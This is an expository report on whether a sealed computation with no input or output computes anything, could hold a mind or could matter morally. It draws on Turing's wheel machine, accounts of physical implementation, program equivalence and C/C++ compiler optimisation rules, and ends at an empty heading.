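# Computation without input or output, and whether it can matter

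## What computationalism claims, and the argument from inputs and outputs

Computationalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for having a mind, whatever material carries it out. Neurons can do this, and so could silicon chips or even pulleys and levers. Philosophers took up the idea in the 1960s, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Theory of Mind* describes it as still one of the most influential and most contentious approaches to the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* stresses that supporters hold that the mind is literally a computing system, not just that it resembles one.

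Most familiar computations take an input and return an output, as when a calculator takes two numbers and returns their sum. But suppose a machine simulates a human brain in full detail inside a shielded box. Its builders loaded the starting state before they closed the lid, no cable runs in or out, and nobody will ever open it. This is a sealed computation, a physical process that supposedly computes but receives no input while it runs and delivers no output. It is not obvious whether such a process computes anything in particular, whether it could contain a mind, or whether such a mind would matter morally. There is a short argument that the answer to all three questions is no, and that computationalists in particular should accept it. Stating the argument properly requires defining some terms.

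### Turing's wheel machine

Much of that vocabulary goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. His *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) explained the digital computer by comparing it with a human clerk who calculates by following a book of rules. The machine has a store, which corresponds to the clerk's paper; an executive unit, which carries out single operations such as adding two numbers; and a control, which makes sure the operations happen in the right order. The store also holds the book of rules, as a "table of instructions". That table is the program, and programming a machine means putting a suitable table into it.

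Underneath, a digital computer belongs to a broader class of machines that jump from one definite condition to another. The current condition of such a machine is its state. Turing illustrated the class with a device small enough to describe completely. A wheel clicks round through 120 degrees once a second, so that it has three resting positions, q1, q2 and q3. A lever, worked from outside, can hold it still. A lamp lights when the wheel stands at q3 and at no other time. The lever is the input and the lamp is the output, and the lamp is also the only sign of the wheel's position that an outsider can see. The whole machine fits in one table:

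| | Wheel at q1 | Wheel at q2 | Wheel at q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next position, lever off (i0) | q2 | q3 | q1 |
| Next position, lever on (i1) | q1 | q2 | q3 |
| Lamp | dark | dark | lit |

Here is a seven-second run that starts at q1. The lever's setting and the wheel's position in each second determine the wheel's position in the next.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
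| Lever | off | off | on | on | off | off | off |
| Wheel | q1 | q2 | q3 | q3 | q3 | q1 | q2 |
| Lamp | dark | dark | lit | lit | lit | dark | dark |

This machine does compute something, if only a little. Started at q1, it counts the seconds that have passed with the lever off, modulo three, and the lamp is lit exactly when the remainder is two. In second 5, the count is two, so the lamp is lit. After one more second with the lever off, the count is three, the remainder is zero, and the lamp goes off.

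The table, considered apart from the physical device, is an automaton, which is an abstract machine defined by a list of states and rules for moving between them. The middle row of the run, q1 q2 q3 q3 q3 q1 q2, is a trace, the sequence of states that a machine passes through on one occasion. If someone welds the lever in the off position, the next state depends only on the present state, and the device becomes an inputless automaton. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, uses the same wheel to make the point that once the input is fixed, the table no longer branches and the machine follows a single path.

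A better-known automaton is the Turing machine, which Turing introduced in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time. A fixed table determines each move from the symbol on the square and the machine's current state. Ordinary computers can mimic any Turing machine until they run out of memory. But the wheel is enough for most of what follows.

### From the table to the metal

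Implementation is the relation between a physical system, such as a brain or a laptop, and the abstract computation it carries out. Much of the dispute over sealed computations is about this relation. Turing conceded that, strictly speaking, no machine jumps between separate states, since everything moves continuously. Treating a light switch as definitely on or definitely off is a convenient fiction. So to find an abstract automaton in a physical system, one has to group the system's physical conditions into states, and people might group them in more than one way.

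The most often discussed definition of implementation comes from the philosopher David Chalmers's *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012). Under this definition, a physical system implements an automaton when its physical states, inputs and outputs can be mapped to those of the automaton so that every rule in the automaton's table has a causal counterpart. If the table has a rule leading from state S and input I to state S′ and output O′, then whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to S and receives an input that maps to I, this must reliably cause it to enter a state that maps to S′ and produce an output that maps to O′.

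"Every rule" covers six cases, since the wheel has three positions and the lever has two. The run above went through only four of them, because nobody pulled the lever while the wheel stood at q1 or q2. Chalmers requires the other two to hold as well, so it must be true that if someone had pulled the lever at q1, the wheel would have stayed there. A requirement on what a system would have done if its state or input had been different is called a counterfactual condition. The oldest account of implementation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls the simple mapping account, has no such condition. It requires only that the physical states actually follow one another in the order the table prescribes.

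### Behaviourism, functionalism and computationalism

Inputs and outputs had a place in theories of mind well before anyone asked about computation without them. Behaviourists explained mental states entirely in terms of inputs and outputs. For an analytic behaviourist, saying that someone is in pain means saying what that person does or is disposed to do, such as wince or complain. The standard counterexample, from the philosopher Hilary Putnam and retold in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), is a race of "super-Spartans" who feel pain as other people do but have trained themselves never to show it or admit to it. A behaviourist has to say that they are not in pain, which seems wrong.

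Functionalists keep the inputs and outputs and add the states between them. As Block (1996) formulates the view in *What is functionalism?*, what makes something a mental state is its causal relations to sensory inputs, behaviour and other mental states. Pain, for example, is the state that tissue damage tends to cause and that tends to cause distress, a wish for it to stop and, in people who don't suppress it, a cry. Block models the idea on automata, and the wheel illustrates it. Its state q3 is the one that lights the lamp, continues while the lever is on, and otherwise leads to a dark state, then another dark state, then back to q3. Nothing more is needed for a state to be q3, and a hydraulic or electronic device could have such a state just as well as a wheel.

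Without the lamp, renaming q1 as q2, q2 as q3 and q3 as q1 leaves the transition rules unchanged. The three states form a ring, and only the lamp distinguished one of them from the others. Block makes the general point that functionalists describe the mind through structures "tacked down to reality only at the inputs and outputs". The wheel without a lamp still differs from a two-position switch or a wheel with four stops, so some structure survives the loss of the output. Much of the disagreement between computationalists and their critics is about whether enough survives to make a definite computation.

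Computationalism is more specific than functionalism. A functionalist can hold that the role of pain includes effects on hormones and bodily regulation that information processing alone could not supply. Chandaria and colleagues point out that such a person is a functionalist but not a computationalist, and that conflating the two views has caused a great deal of confusion. Some writers also use "computationalism" for the claim that mental processes are computations, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor insisted does not commit anyone to defining mental states by their function. In this report, the word means the stronger claim that the right computation suffices for a mind.

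Chalmers argues in two steps that implementing the right computation suffices for having a mind. First, a computation is an abstract specification of causal organisation, meaning which parts of a system affect which others and how. Second, mental properties stay the same as long as the causal organisation does, apart from those like knowledge that depend partly on the surroundings. Most properties can change even when the causal organisation doesn't. For example, an aeroplane moved to the ground with all its internal causal links intact is no longer flying. To show that conscious experience can't change in this way, Chalmers supposes that replacing a circuit of neurons with a silicon circuit of identical organisation would change someone's experience from red to blue. If both circuits were installed with a switch between them, flipping it back and forth would make the experience alternate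 between red and blue. The person would notice nothing, because every thought and every disposition to speak would stay the same. Chalmers regards this as absurd. The argument depends on treating noticing as a matter of how a system functions, which an opponent can reject. Still, it gives computationalists a positive reason for their view, based on causal organisation rather than behaviour.

### What "does nothing" can mean

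The claim that a sealed computation does nothing can mean at least three things, and confusing them makes the case against sealed minds look easier than it is.

It can mean that the process *changes nothing physical*, which is false of any running machine. With its lever welded and its lamp removed, the wheel still clicks round, wears down its bearing and slightly warms the air.

It can mean that there is no fact about which computation the process carries out. With its lever and lamp, the wheel kept count of free seconds. Without them, one person might say that it is still counting in threes and another that it is just turning, and it is unclear what would settle the disagreement.

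It can also mean that the process contains nobody with moral status, which is the property of counting morally for one's own sake.

These claims appear to be independent. An electric heater changes a good deal without computing much. A pocket calculator that adds two and two computes something definite, but few people think that anything inside it matters for its own sake. So anyone who argues from one sense to another needs a premise connecting them.

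### The argument

The following argument supplies such premises. It is a reconstruction from claims that different people defend separately, and the whole argument should not be attributed to any one of them.

1. The way a process's outputs depend on its inputs fixes what the process computes.
2. A sealed process has neither inputs nor outputs.
3. So a sealed process computes nothing in particular.
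4. For computationalism, a mind exists only in virtue of a definite computation.
5. So, by computationalism's own standard, a sealed process has no mind.
6. A sealed process has no effects outside itself either, so it cannot matter.

The "only" in premise 4 makes it stronger than the claim that the right computation is enough for a mind. Someone who accepts just the weaker claim could allow that a sealed process has a mind for some other reason, so step 5 would not follow. Line 6 makes a separate argument, which relies on the unstated principle that only things with outside effects can matter. If that principle is true, a sealed process could not matter even if it did have a mind.

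Almost every line of the argument has opponents. Premise 1 gets support from people who study physical computing. *When does a control system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2026) holds that a physical system computes only when some entity uses it, by encoding a problem into the system and decoding an answer from it. The user need not be conscious and can even be a bacterium. An earlier statement of the same theory, *When does a physical system compute?* (2013), adds that the presence of encoding and decoding is an objective fact. The theory differs slightly from premise 1, but it also implies that a box nobody uses does not compute. Chalmers rejects premise 1 because, on the causal account, the organisation between input and output is part of the computation itself. Some computationalists are drawn to both views. *The conscious tape*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong,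 describes its writer switching between the idea that consciousness is what a computation produces and the idea that it is the computing.

Premise 2 depends on what counts as an input, though it looks like a mere definition. Chalmers notes that Turing machines, as usually understood, take all their input at the start and have no output apart from what is on the tape. By that standard, the builders gave the sealed box its input when they loaded it, and its unread output is in its memory.

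Step 3 follows from premises 1 and 2. Putnam separately supported it in 1988 by arguing that nearly any object can count as implementing any inputless automaton. Chalmers replies that Putnam's mappings violate the counterfactual condition, and Bishop answers that what would have happened in other circumstances cannot affect experience.

Premise 4 is only about what computationalists are committed to. The philosopher John Searle denies that carrying out any computation suffices for a mind, but that is an objection to computationalism, not to the premise. The people with a reason to dispute the premise are those who hold the sufficiency claim and nothing stronger. Chalmers is not obviously one of them, since he is willing to argue that systems have minds in virtue of the computations they implement.

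That leaves line 6. The super-Spartans feel pain but show no sign of it, and it would be odd to conclude that their pain does not matter. Chandaria and colleagues define a moral patient as an entity whose interests, well-being or suffering moral agents must take into account, a definition that does not require outside effects. But a commenter under *The conscious tape* asks whether anyone would have a duty to switch on a dormant, morally significant machine that has no input devices, and suggests that an agent's right to exist may make no sense without a right to interact with the world. Another commenter replies that one should ask the same question about a comatose human.

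## Whether a computation is defined by its inputs and outputs

The argument against sealed minds starts from the premise that how a process's outputs depend on its inputs determines what it computes. Much of computer science seems to take this for granted, because much of it is about functions. A mathematical function is just the complete list of its inputs paired with their outputs. Addition, for example, pairs (2, 3) with 5 and (10, 4) with 14. A procedure is a method for getting from the input to the output. One procedure for addition starts at the first number and counts up once for each unit in the second. Another adds column by column and carries. Both always give the right answer, but a child can know one without knowing the other.

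Turing machines cannot compute most functions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so most functions have no procedure. Every program is a finite text, so all programs could in principle go in a single numbered list, but there are too many functions on the whole numbers for any list to hold.

The word "computation" could refer to the function computed or to the procedure that computes it. *Computing Mechanisms* (Piccinini, 2007) gives the mathematical definition, which is about the steps of the procedure. Given a list of instructions for turning one string of letters into another, a computation is a sequence of strings in which each string after the first comes from the one before by an instruction on the list. Typically the first string contains an input and the last contains an output, and Piccinini thinks a general rule should connect the two. But he allows that where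 nobody can state such a rule separately from the program, the program itself may count as the rule.

### Machines that start from a blank tape

A definition of computation that requires input would exclude the machines that founded the theory. In 1936, Turing wanted to know which real numbers have digits that a machine could print one after another, and his machines began with a blank tape. His first example has four states. It prints 0, skips a square, prints 1, skips a square and repeats, which gives the binary digits of one third. Another machine could print the digits of π, and neither machine reads anything it did not write itself.

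These machines have no final output either, since Turing regarded a machine that stopped printing digits as a failure. He even dealt with functions of whole numbers this way. A machine for squaring prints 0, a single 1, 0, four 1s, 0, nine 1s, and so on. To find the square of three, someone counts the 1s between the third 0 and the fourth. The machine prints every square in turn without being given a number to square. The universal machine was different, because it needed a description on its tape of the machine it was to imitate.

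Piccinini acknowledges all this in a footnote. He writes that Turing's computations all begin from the same input, the empty string, and that rules still specify which strings each one produces. He adds that one can define analogues of ordinary computations that lack inputs, outputs or both. He calls these "computations", in quotation marks, and sets them aside as of little interest for his purposes.

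The view that a computation is defined by its inputs and outputs can accommodate a machine that starts with a blank tape, because the output alone could determine what the machine computes. A machine that prints the binary digits 0101… would then compute one third. The view is harder to defend when two very different programs without input print the same thing, because it implies that they perform the same computation.

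### Building the input into the program

A program might accept two numbers, x and y, and return x + y. If we replace x with 2 in the code, the program takes one input and returns 2 + y. If we also replace y with 3, it takes no input. When run, it adds 2 and 3, prints 5 and stops.

The s-m-n theorem, proved by the logician Stephen Kleene, guarantees a mechanical method for doing this to any program. Given a program p and a value a for some of its inputs, the method produces a new program, s(p, a). For every value b of the remaining inputs, s(p, a) run on b gives the same result as p run on a and b, or runs forever if p would. The name comes from Kleene's notation, in which m is the number of inputs that the method fixes and n is the number it leaves open. If it leaves none open, the result is a program without input. For a Turing machine with inputs 2 and 3, the new machine writes 2 and 3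 on its blank tape, returns to the first square, and then follows the old machine's table.

After its first steps, an adder with 2 and 3 built in goes through the same states as an adder that received those numbers from outside. But the two map inputs to outputs very differently. The built-in adder has only the single output 5, as does a program that subtracts 4 from 9 or one that just prints 5. Anyone who thinks that inputs and outputs define a computation has to say that these three programs compute the same thing, and that the built-in adder has more in common with the program that prints 5 than with the adder it was made from.

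Some computationalists reject this. *Eight questions for computationalists*, a LessWrong post, asks what it means to say that a machine computed 2 + 2. One commenter answers that the machine must have an algorithm, perhaps as a subroutine, that accepts two numbers and almost always returns their sum, and that a program that always outputs 4 doesn't qualify. The adder with 2 and 3 built in does qualify by this standard, because it still contains the general adder. Another commenter says that a program reading out stored digits of π isn't calculating π. Both processes take no input and produce the same output, so inputs and outputs can't distinguish them.

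A universal machine does the reverse by taking another machine's program as part of its input, so the user supplies what had been built in. How much of a run counts as input therefore depends on what the designer chose to build in, and two designers could choose differently for runs that are otherwise alike.

### Input at the start and input along the way

A Turing machine's whole input string is on the tape before it starts, whereas Turing's wheel takes input through the lever every second it runs. In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, Wolpert and Korbel (2025) think this difference matters for natural systems. They call brains continual computational systems because new inputs arrive at random times, each input requires a different task, and the tasks overlap. A commenter under *Eight questions for computationalists* goes further, saying the Turing machine model completely fails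 to capture one aspect of consciousness, which is that people think while still receiving data from their senses.

The difference between computing with input and computing without it is smaller than it looks. The physicist Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, describes a computer that nobody touches as a single function F from states to states. The computer goes from state s to F(s), then to F(F(s)), and so on. When a user types something, the state changes from s to some other state s′, and the computer keeps applying F. Seen this way, an input during the run interrupts the computation and restarts it from a new state. The machine is closed between inputs and stays closed after the last keystroke.

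Wolpert and Korbel model an agent that benefits from thinking ahead. At first, the agent's memory has some correlation with its environment, left over from earlier observations. The memory and environment then evolve independently while the agent computes. Afterwards, the memory sets the agent's action, and the agent and its environment interact again. An ordinary calculator is just as isolated between the press of the equals key and the moment the display lights up. If isolation alone prevented computing, neither the agent nor the calculator would ever compute. Unlike them, the sealed box never interacts with its environment again.

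A computation whose inputs are all written out in advance can't include a live conversation, because in a conversation the next input may depend on the last output. But the other party can be simulated too. If a simulation contains a brain, a room, a window and a friend to talk to, the brain receives input throughout, although the simulation as a whole receives none. Whether the process has inputs then depends on whether "the process" means the brain or the whole simulation.

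Conway's Game of Life is a well-known closed system of this kind. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead and each with eight neighbours. At each tick, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Nothing enters the grid after the first tick. Three live cells in a row turn into a column, then back into a row, and so on for ever. Stoica lists the game among the universal systems, which can simulate any Turing machine, so one could lay out a starting pattern that adds 2 and 3.

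Wolpert and Korbel note that in the family of grid systems to which the game belongs, nothing specifies in advance how patterns encode inputs or outputs. If the whole starting pattern counts as the input and everything after it as the computation, then a sealed box has inputs and outputs too, and the argument loses its second premise. To keep that premise, a defender of the argument needs a stricter, more physical idea of input and output, on which something has to enter the system and something has to leave it.

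### Accounts of physical computation

Piccinini defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to generate output strings from input strings, and possibly internal states, by a rule that applies to all strings. The strings consist of physical digits, such as voltages near one of two standard values. Input devices turn outside stimuli into strings of digits, processors transform strings into other strings, and output devices deliver results to the environment. Piccinini wants the account to imply that planets and the weather don't compute. Part of his reason is that initial conditions are not inputs, since they can't enter the system, persist within it and leave.

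Whether a sealed box is a computing mechanism in Piccinini's sense depends on how it came to be sealed and on which part of it one considers. "Function" here means what something is for, as a heart is for pumping, and an artefact that fails to perform its function still has it. An ordinary computer with its cables cut therefore remains a computing mechanism. A box designed from the start to run sealed is a harder case. Its makers' data came in through a cable, which makes the data a better candidate for an input than the starting position of a planet. But the data never goes out, and the box was never meant to deliver results to anyone, so the box as a whole may not be a computing mechanism.

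The parts of a sealed box still compute on Piccinini's account. He describes computers as built from logic gates, which take one or two digits and return one or two, and he treats an adder as a larger component made of gates. Inside the box, gates still receive digits from other gates, and the adder still gets strings from memory and returns sums. Piccinini also compares computers with automatic looms that execute programs, which he thinks don't compute because they perform the same operations whatever passes through them. The box's processor does respond to the strings in its memory and would have done different things with different ones. So the account seems to imply that a purpose-built sealed box may not be a computing mechanism itself, even though it is full of them.

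Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, object to accounts like this one because, they argue, the physical facts don't settle how to divide a system into states or where to draw its boundary. The box illustrates the worry about boundaries. Piccinini's general reply to such worries is that a heart may be for pumping in one explanation and for making noises in another, but once people fix what they want explained, the answer is objective. That is a fair reply about gates and adders, since "the adder computes" and "the box as a whole does not" can both be true. It helps less with whether the box contains a mind, because computationalists need to know which boundary is relevant to having one. Dewhurst, in *Computing Mechanisms and Autopoietic Systems*, suggests a looser idea of input by comparing the input and output components of a computing mechanism with the relation between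 an autopoietic system and its environment. An autopoietic system is one that produces and maintains itself, as a living cell does. A cell's internal organisation is as definite in still water as in a stream, even though the cell has less to respond to in still water.

Horsman and colleagues are stricter, because they require a user. They call this user a "representational entity", meaning a physical thing that owns the problem and wants the solution. Suppose a shopkeeper wants the total price of two items that cost 2 and 3. The shopkeeper turns this into an addition problem and presses keys, which sets the calculator's initial physical state. Its circuits then change state until the display shows a numeral, which the shopkeeper reads as a price. The device performs correctly, and the shopkeeper has used it correctly, only if this price matches the one given by arithmetic, within a small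 permitted error ε. Dehghani and Caterina (2023), in *Physical Computing*, explain that in ordinary science, people use an abstract theory to predict what a physical system will do, whereas computer users use a physical system to predict the result of an abstract calculation.

In a sealed box, the encoding has taken place but the decoding never will, so on this account the box isn't computing. Oddly, this makes whether the box was computing depend on what happens later. If somebody breaks it open after a year and reads off an answer, the cycle is complete and the box seems to have been computing all along. If nobody does, the same year of identical physical events contained no computation. One can accept this, since many descriptions depend on later events, as when a sketch turns out to have been the first draft of a novel. But nobody expects a property like being a first draft to determine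 whether a process is conscious. It also isn't obvious that the user has to be outside the box. Horsman and colleagues accept a bacterium as a user, and its signalling machinery is inside it. By the same reasoning, one part of a simulated brain might use another part inside the sealed box, posing problems to it and acting on the results.

Dehghani and Caterina criticize the account for a different reason. They think it describes the mapping between physical and abstract states too vaguely, and so risks implying, as the simple mapping account does, that almost everything computes. They would require the mapping to preserve composition, so that running one physical process after another must correspond to running one program after another.

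*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) responds to Horsman and colleagues by denying that encoding and decoding is the only conception of computation. Under its version of the counterfactual condition, a system implements a computation when disturbing its mechanisms would systematically change its later states. Turing's wheel would pass this test even with its lever welded and its lamp gone. If someone pushed it by hand from q1 to q3, its next position would be q1 instead of q2. A locked lid prevents anyone from testing a sealed box, but it doesn't change what the result would be.

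The definition that relies most on inputs and outputs is the physicist Wolpert's, in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*. He devised it to prove that no computer can correctly predict everything about the universe it belongs to. An input partition sorts all possible histories of the universe into groups according to what the input was, and an output partition sorts them according to the output. Each normally has at least two groups. A physical computer is simply a pair of such partitions, one for input and one for output. Wolpert doesn't require anyone to identify a particular device, and the whole universe may count as the computer. Two computers are copies of each other if the same inputs are compatible with the same outputs in both, however differently they work inside.

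A sealed box easily meets this definition. If we partition its possible histories by what the builders loaded for the inputs, and by what is in the memory a year later for the outputs, the box is a computer, whether or not anyone looks. But almost anything else is also a computer under a suitable pair of partitions. Because we can choose the inputs and outputs so freely, the definition can't determine which computation the box carries out.

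Twenty-five years later, with Korbel, Wolpert defines the matter differently. Wolpert and Korbel begin with an abstract machine and assign to each of its states y a set φ(y) of physical states, with no overlap between the sets. Let g(y) be the machine's next state, and let f be the rule by which the physical system changes over the same time. The system emulates the machine if, for every y,

f(φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(y)).

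In words, a system that starts anywhere in the set for one machine state must end up in the set for the next. "Every y" includes machine states that the system doesn't visit on a given occasion. The definition doesn't mention inputs or outputs, so a sealed box can emulate a machine. Wolpert and Korbel say that a computer made by people needs an input system and an output system if any human is to use it, but they leave the study of such combined systems to future work. A sealed box can generally emulate many machines, often infinitely many, because other assignments of physical states also satisfy the condition. Wolpert and Korbel suggest limiting how hard the assignment may be to calculate, since otherwise nearly all the computation could happen in calculating the assignment rather than in the physical system.

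### One gate, two functions

If a computation were defined by its inputs and outputs, then knowing what a device's inputs and outputs are, and how it responds to every input, would settle what it computes. A simple logic gate is a counterexample. It has two input wires and one output wire, each at either 0 or 5 volts, and the output is at 5 volts only if both inputs are.

| Input A | Input B | Output | If 5 volts means "true" | If 0 volts means "true" |
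|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

Under the first labelling, the gate computes AND, which is true only when both inputs are true. Under the second, it computes OR, which is true when at least one input is. The same voltages fit both functions. Stoica analyses a similar device, with a knob and a switch as inputs and a pointer as output. People can choose the labels for each of the three separately, and the eight possible labellings give eight different functions.

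Wiring the gate into a larger circuit doesn't settle whether it computes AND or OR. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on every wire means renaming every AND gate as an OR gate and vice versa, but the new description fits the hardware as well as the old one. People usually choose between the descriptions by looking at something at the edge of the system, such as a lamp they have agreed to read as "yes". Stoica thinks that even this is only a convention, and that it seems objective because people anchor it in the user interface. He then argues that a thinking computer would have many conflicting thoughts at once, and concludes that thinking isn't computation.

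Piccinini denies that there is any conflict. People can label digits with different letters, but he calls the results "notational variants" that all attribute the same computation to the mechanism. The computation depends on how the mechanism treats its digits, which is the same in both columns of the table. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) is compatible with both views. It says that a system implements a computation if some permitted translation of the system has the right causal structure, so whether it does depends on which translations one permits. People who believe that computing requires representing something can forbid a translation that turns representations of truth into representations of falsehood, while others can permit it.

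Either way, the premise that inputs and outputs define a computation needs revising. If AND and OR are different computations, knowing every input and output voltage doesn't settle which one the gate performs. If they are the same computation under two names, the gate computes a pattern of responses that doesn't depend on how the voltages are labeled. Sealing a box removes whatever fixed the labels on its inputs and outputs, so the critic of sealed minds has a point about meaning. But a computationalist who identifies the mind with the pattern can say that the mind never depended on those labels.

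### The same output by different work

Even when everyone agrees on the labels, inputs and outputs can leave out most of what a machine does. For example, one machine reads a whole number and prints 0. A second machine reads a whole number and tests whether it is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 4 and so on up to its square root. It stores the result in memory, then prints 0 whatever the result. Given 91, the second machine finds on its sixth division that 7 is a divisor and stores "not prime". Given 97, it makes eight divisions, finds no divisor and stores "prime".

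These machines compute the same function, which pairs every number with 0. By Wolpert's definition, with the printed digit as the output, they are copies of each other. Yet only one of them tests for primality, and this difference doesn't depend on how anyone describes them. If someone changed the remainder to zero during the testing machine's sixth division of 97, the machine would store "not prime". If its printer were reconnected to the memory cell that holds the verdict, it would print whether each number is prime. The other machine only prints 0, so it has no remainder to change and no verdict to print. Causal accounts of implementation require this kind of internal difference, but a definition by inputs and outputs leaves it out.

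Wolpert and Korbel make a similar distinction about existing mathematical work. Some researchers have constructed idealised fluid flows in which a particle starting from a particular point passes through a particular region if and only if a given Turing machine halts. In one sense, these flows are as powerful as any computer. But Wolpert and Korbel decline to say that they emulate Turing machines, partly because the constructions don't track the Turing machine's intermediate states.

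Many computationalists care about those states. *Eight questions for computationalists* asks whether any computation that gives the same outputs for the same inputs must feel the same from the inside, or whether the intermediate steps matter. Several commenters say the steps matter, and one of them adds that a giant table of stored answers would not be conscious. Another commenter leans towards the view that only inputs and outputs matter, but only if they are defined broadly enough that a person's internal monologue counts as both. By that definition, the stored verdict is an output too, because one part of the testing machine produces it and another part could read it. The two machines then have different outputs, so they no longer count against the premise that inputs and outputs define the computation. But a sealed simulation of a brain would also have inputs and outputs, because its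 parts pass them to each other at every step, so a sealed process could no longer be said to have neither.

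## Whether a program with no observable effect does anything

The machine that tests numbers for primality and the machine that only prints 0 are interchangeable for anyone who just reads the printout. Programming-language theorists have a precise version of this idea. Two programs are contextually equivalent when no larger program would behave differently if it contained one instead of the other. Accattoli, Lancelot and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Equivalence*, trace the definition to work by Morris in 1968 and describe it as the standard notion of program equivalence. A context C is a program with a hole in it, and C[p] is the result of putting program p into the hole. Then p and q are equivalent, written p ≃ q, under this condition:

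p ≃ q if and only if, for every context C, C[p] halts exactly when C[q] halts.

*Bialgebraic Reasoning on Higher-Order Program Equivalence* (2024) informally describes contexts as tests. Even if we can observe only whether a program halts, a context can turn other differences between programs into a difference in halting. For example, a context that halts if the result is 5 and otherwise loops forever distinguishes a program that returns 5 from one that returns 6.

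*Operational methods in semantics* (2025) points out that the definition still requires choosing which contexts to allow and what to observe. For example, we must decide whether a context can read the primality tester's stored result.

If a program receives nothing, sends nothing while it runs and returns nothing at the end, an observer can tell only whether it halts. So a sealed brain simulation that eventually stops is contextually equivalent to a program that stops immediately, and one that runs for ever is equivalent to an empty endless loop. Accattoli and colleagues describe contextual equivalence as a black-box principle, which ignores the structure of the programs it compares. They contrast this external view with an internal one that studies a program in isolation, including how long it takes and how much memory it needs. To infer from external equivalence that two programs have the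 same mental properties, a critic of sealed minds would need something like behaviourism about programs, and the super-Spartans count against that as much as against behaviourism about people.

### What a compiler may delete

A compiler translates a program from the language people write into instructions for a processor, and usually tries to make it faster on the way. The languages C and C++ have written standards that limit what it may change. *General principles*, a chapter of the C++ working draft, describes an imaginary "abstract machine" that carries out programs step by step, and then requires real compilers to reproduce only its observable behaviour. The draft lists what that includes:

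- data that the program delivers to its host system for writing into files;
- exchanges with interactive devices, so that a question appears before the program waits for the answer;
- every access to a variable that the programmer has marked "volatile".

The compiler can change anything else, as long as the result is the same as if the program had followed the language's rules. Programmers call this the as-if rule. *Program execution*, the corresponding part of the C standard, has a similar list.

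Here is a program fragment that adds up the whole numbers from one to a billion:

```
long long total = 0;
for (long long i = 1; i <= 1000000000; i++)
    total = total + i;
```

Suppose the program never prints the total or uses it for anything. LLVM, the compiler toolkit behind the C++ compiler Clang, has a component that deletes dead loops. It deletes a loop if the number of rounds is finite and computable, if the loop has no side effects or volatile instructions, and if it contributes nothing to the value the surrounding function returns. This loop meets all the conditions, so the compiled program doesn't contain it. By the same reasoning, a good compiler could turn the primality tester into the machine that only prints 0, provided nothing ever reads the stored verdict. Dead code can also be part of a program that does other things, much as a mind might contain a process that never affects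 the rest of it.

The phrase "observable behavior" came from Doug Gwyn, who took part in discussions of the C standard before its adoption. Asked whether a program with no output was observable, Gwyn (1989) answered in *Semi constant expressions* that a compiler could reduce a purely computational process to nothing and still meet the standard, and predicted that some vendors would do so for common benchmarks. People who benchmark code still have to guard against this. A contributor to *Fixing Zig benchmark where std.mem.doNotOptimizeAway was ignored*, a forum discussion about the Zig programming language, recommends printing a short digest of the results so that the compiler can't discard the work that produced them.

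If the program printed the total, the compiler would have to preserve the answer but not necessarily the loop. Godbolt (2025), in *When compilers surprise you*, compiled a similar function, which added up the numbers below a given value v. The GCC compiler kept a loop but added two numbers per round. Clang replaced the loop with the formula v(v − 1)/2, which gives the same sum. For the fragment above, a compiler could work out the answer in advance and produce a program that prints 500,000,000,500,000,000 without doing the billion additions.

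If a compiler's freedom to delete some steps meant that those steps did nothing, then the additions would do nothing even in a program that prints their sum. Most of what happens inside a simulated brain would likewise do nothing, even if the brain were talking to people, because a compiler may replace any of its internal steps with others that lead to the same words. This would be a much more general objection to computationalism than the argument against sealed minds, and it would have little to do with whether the mind is sealed.

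Marking the variable `total` as volatile preserves the additions. Programmers use the mark for memory that something outside the program may read or change, such as the control register of a device. The compiler then has to keep every access, even if nothing outside the program ever reads that memory. So a program in a sealed box could have plenty of observable behaviour in the C++ sense. A version of the loop compiled without the mark, but with optimisation turned off, may perform the same billion additions as the marked version, although only the marked one has observable behaviour while it does so.

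### Time, heat and programs that never stop

Running time is on neither standard's list, and could hardly be, since people use optimising compilers to change how long programs take. Theorists leave it out for a related reason. They want 2 + 3 to be equivalent to 5, because evaluating an expression should not change what it means. But 2 + 3 takes an extra step to evaluate, so the two would not be equivalent if contexts could count steps. Accattoli and colleagues get round this by counting only the steps in which a program interacts with its context. This does not help with a sealed program, because its count would be zero however long it ran.

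Heat is even further outside what the standards cover, because the abstract machine has no temperature. The same program can run on a phone or in a data centre.

Programs that never stop are harder to judge. In theory, whether a program halts always counts as observable, so deleting an endless loop changes what the program does. But compilers often can't determine whether a loop ends. For example, a loop might try one number after another until it finds an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, and whether such a number exists is an open question. Since 2011, the C++ standard has let compilers assume that every thread eventually finishes, performs input or output, accesses something volatile or synchronises with another thread. According to GCC's *Options That Control Optimization*, GCC normally makes this assumption for loops that have an exit when it optimises modern C++.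 It can then remove the search if nothing uses the result, even without proof that the search would end.

Because of this assumption, Clang could remove an empty endless loop and let the processor run on into whatever code came next, so a short test program printed "Hello world!" from a function that nothing had called. In March 2024, the C++ committee adopted a rule that gives certain trivial infinite loops a defined meaning (Cooksey, 2024, *Note about infinite loops and execution steps*). The rule covers only loops with nothing in them, so it doesn't apply to a C++ program that silently updates a simulated brain for ever. In C, by contrast, a compiler has to keep a loop endless if its condition is a constant, but it may remove the calculations inside, so a program that simulates a brain for ever may become one that does nothing for ever.

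### The physical cost of running

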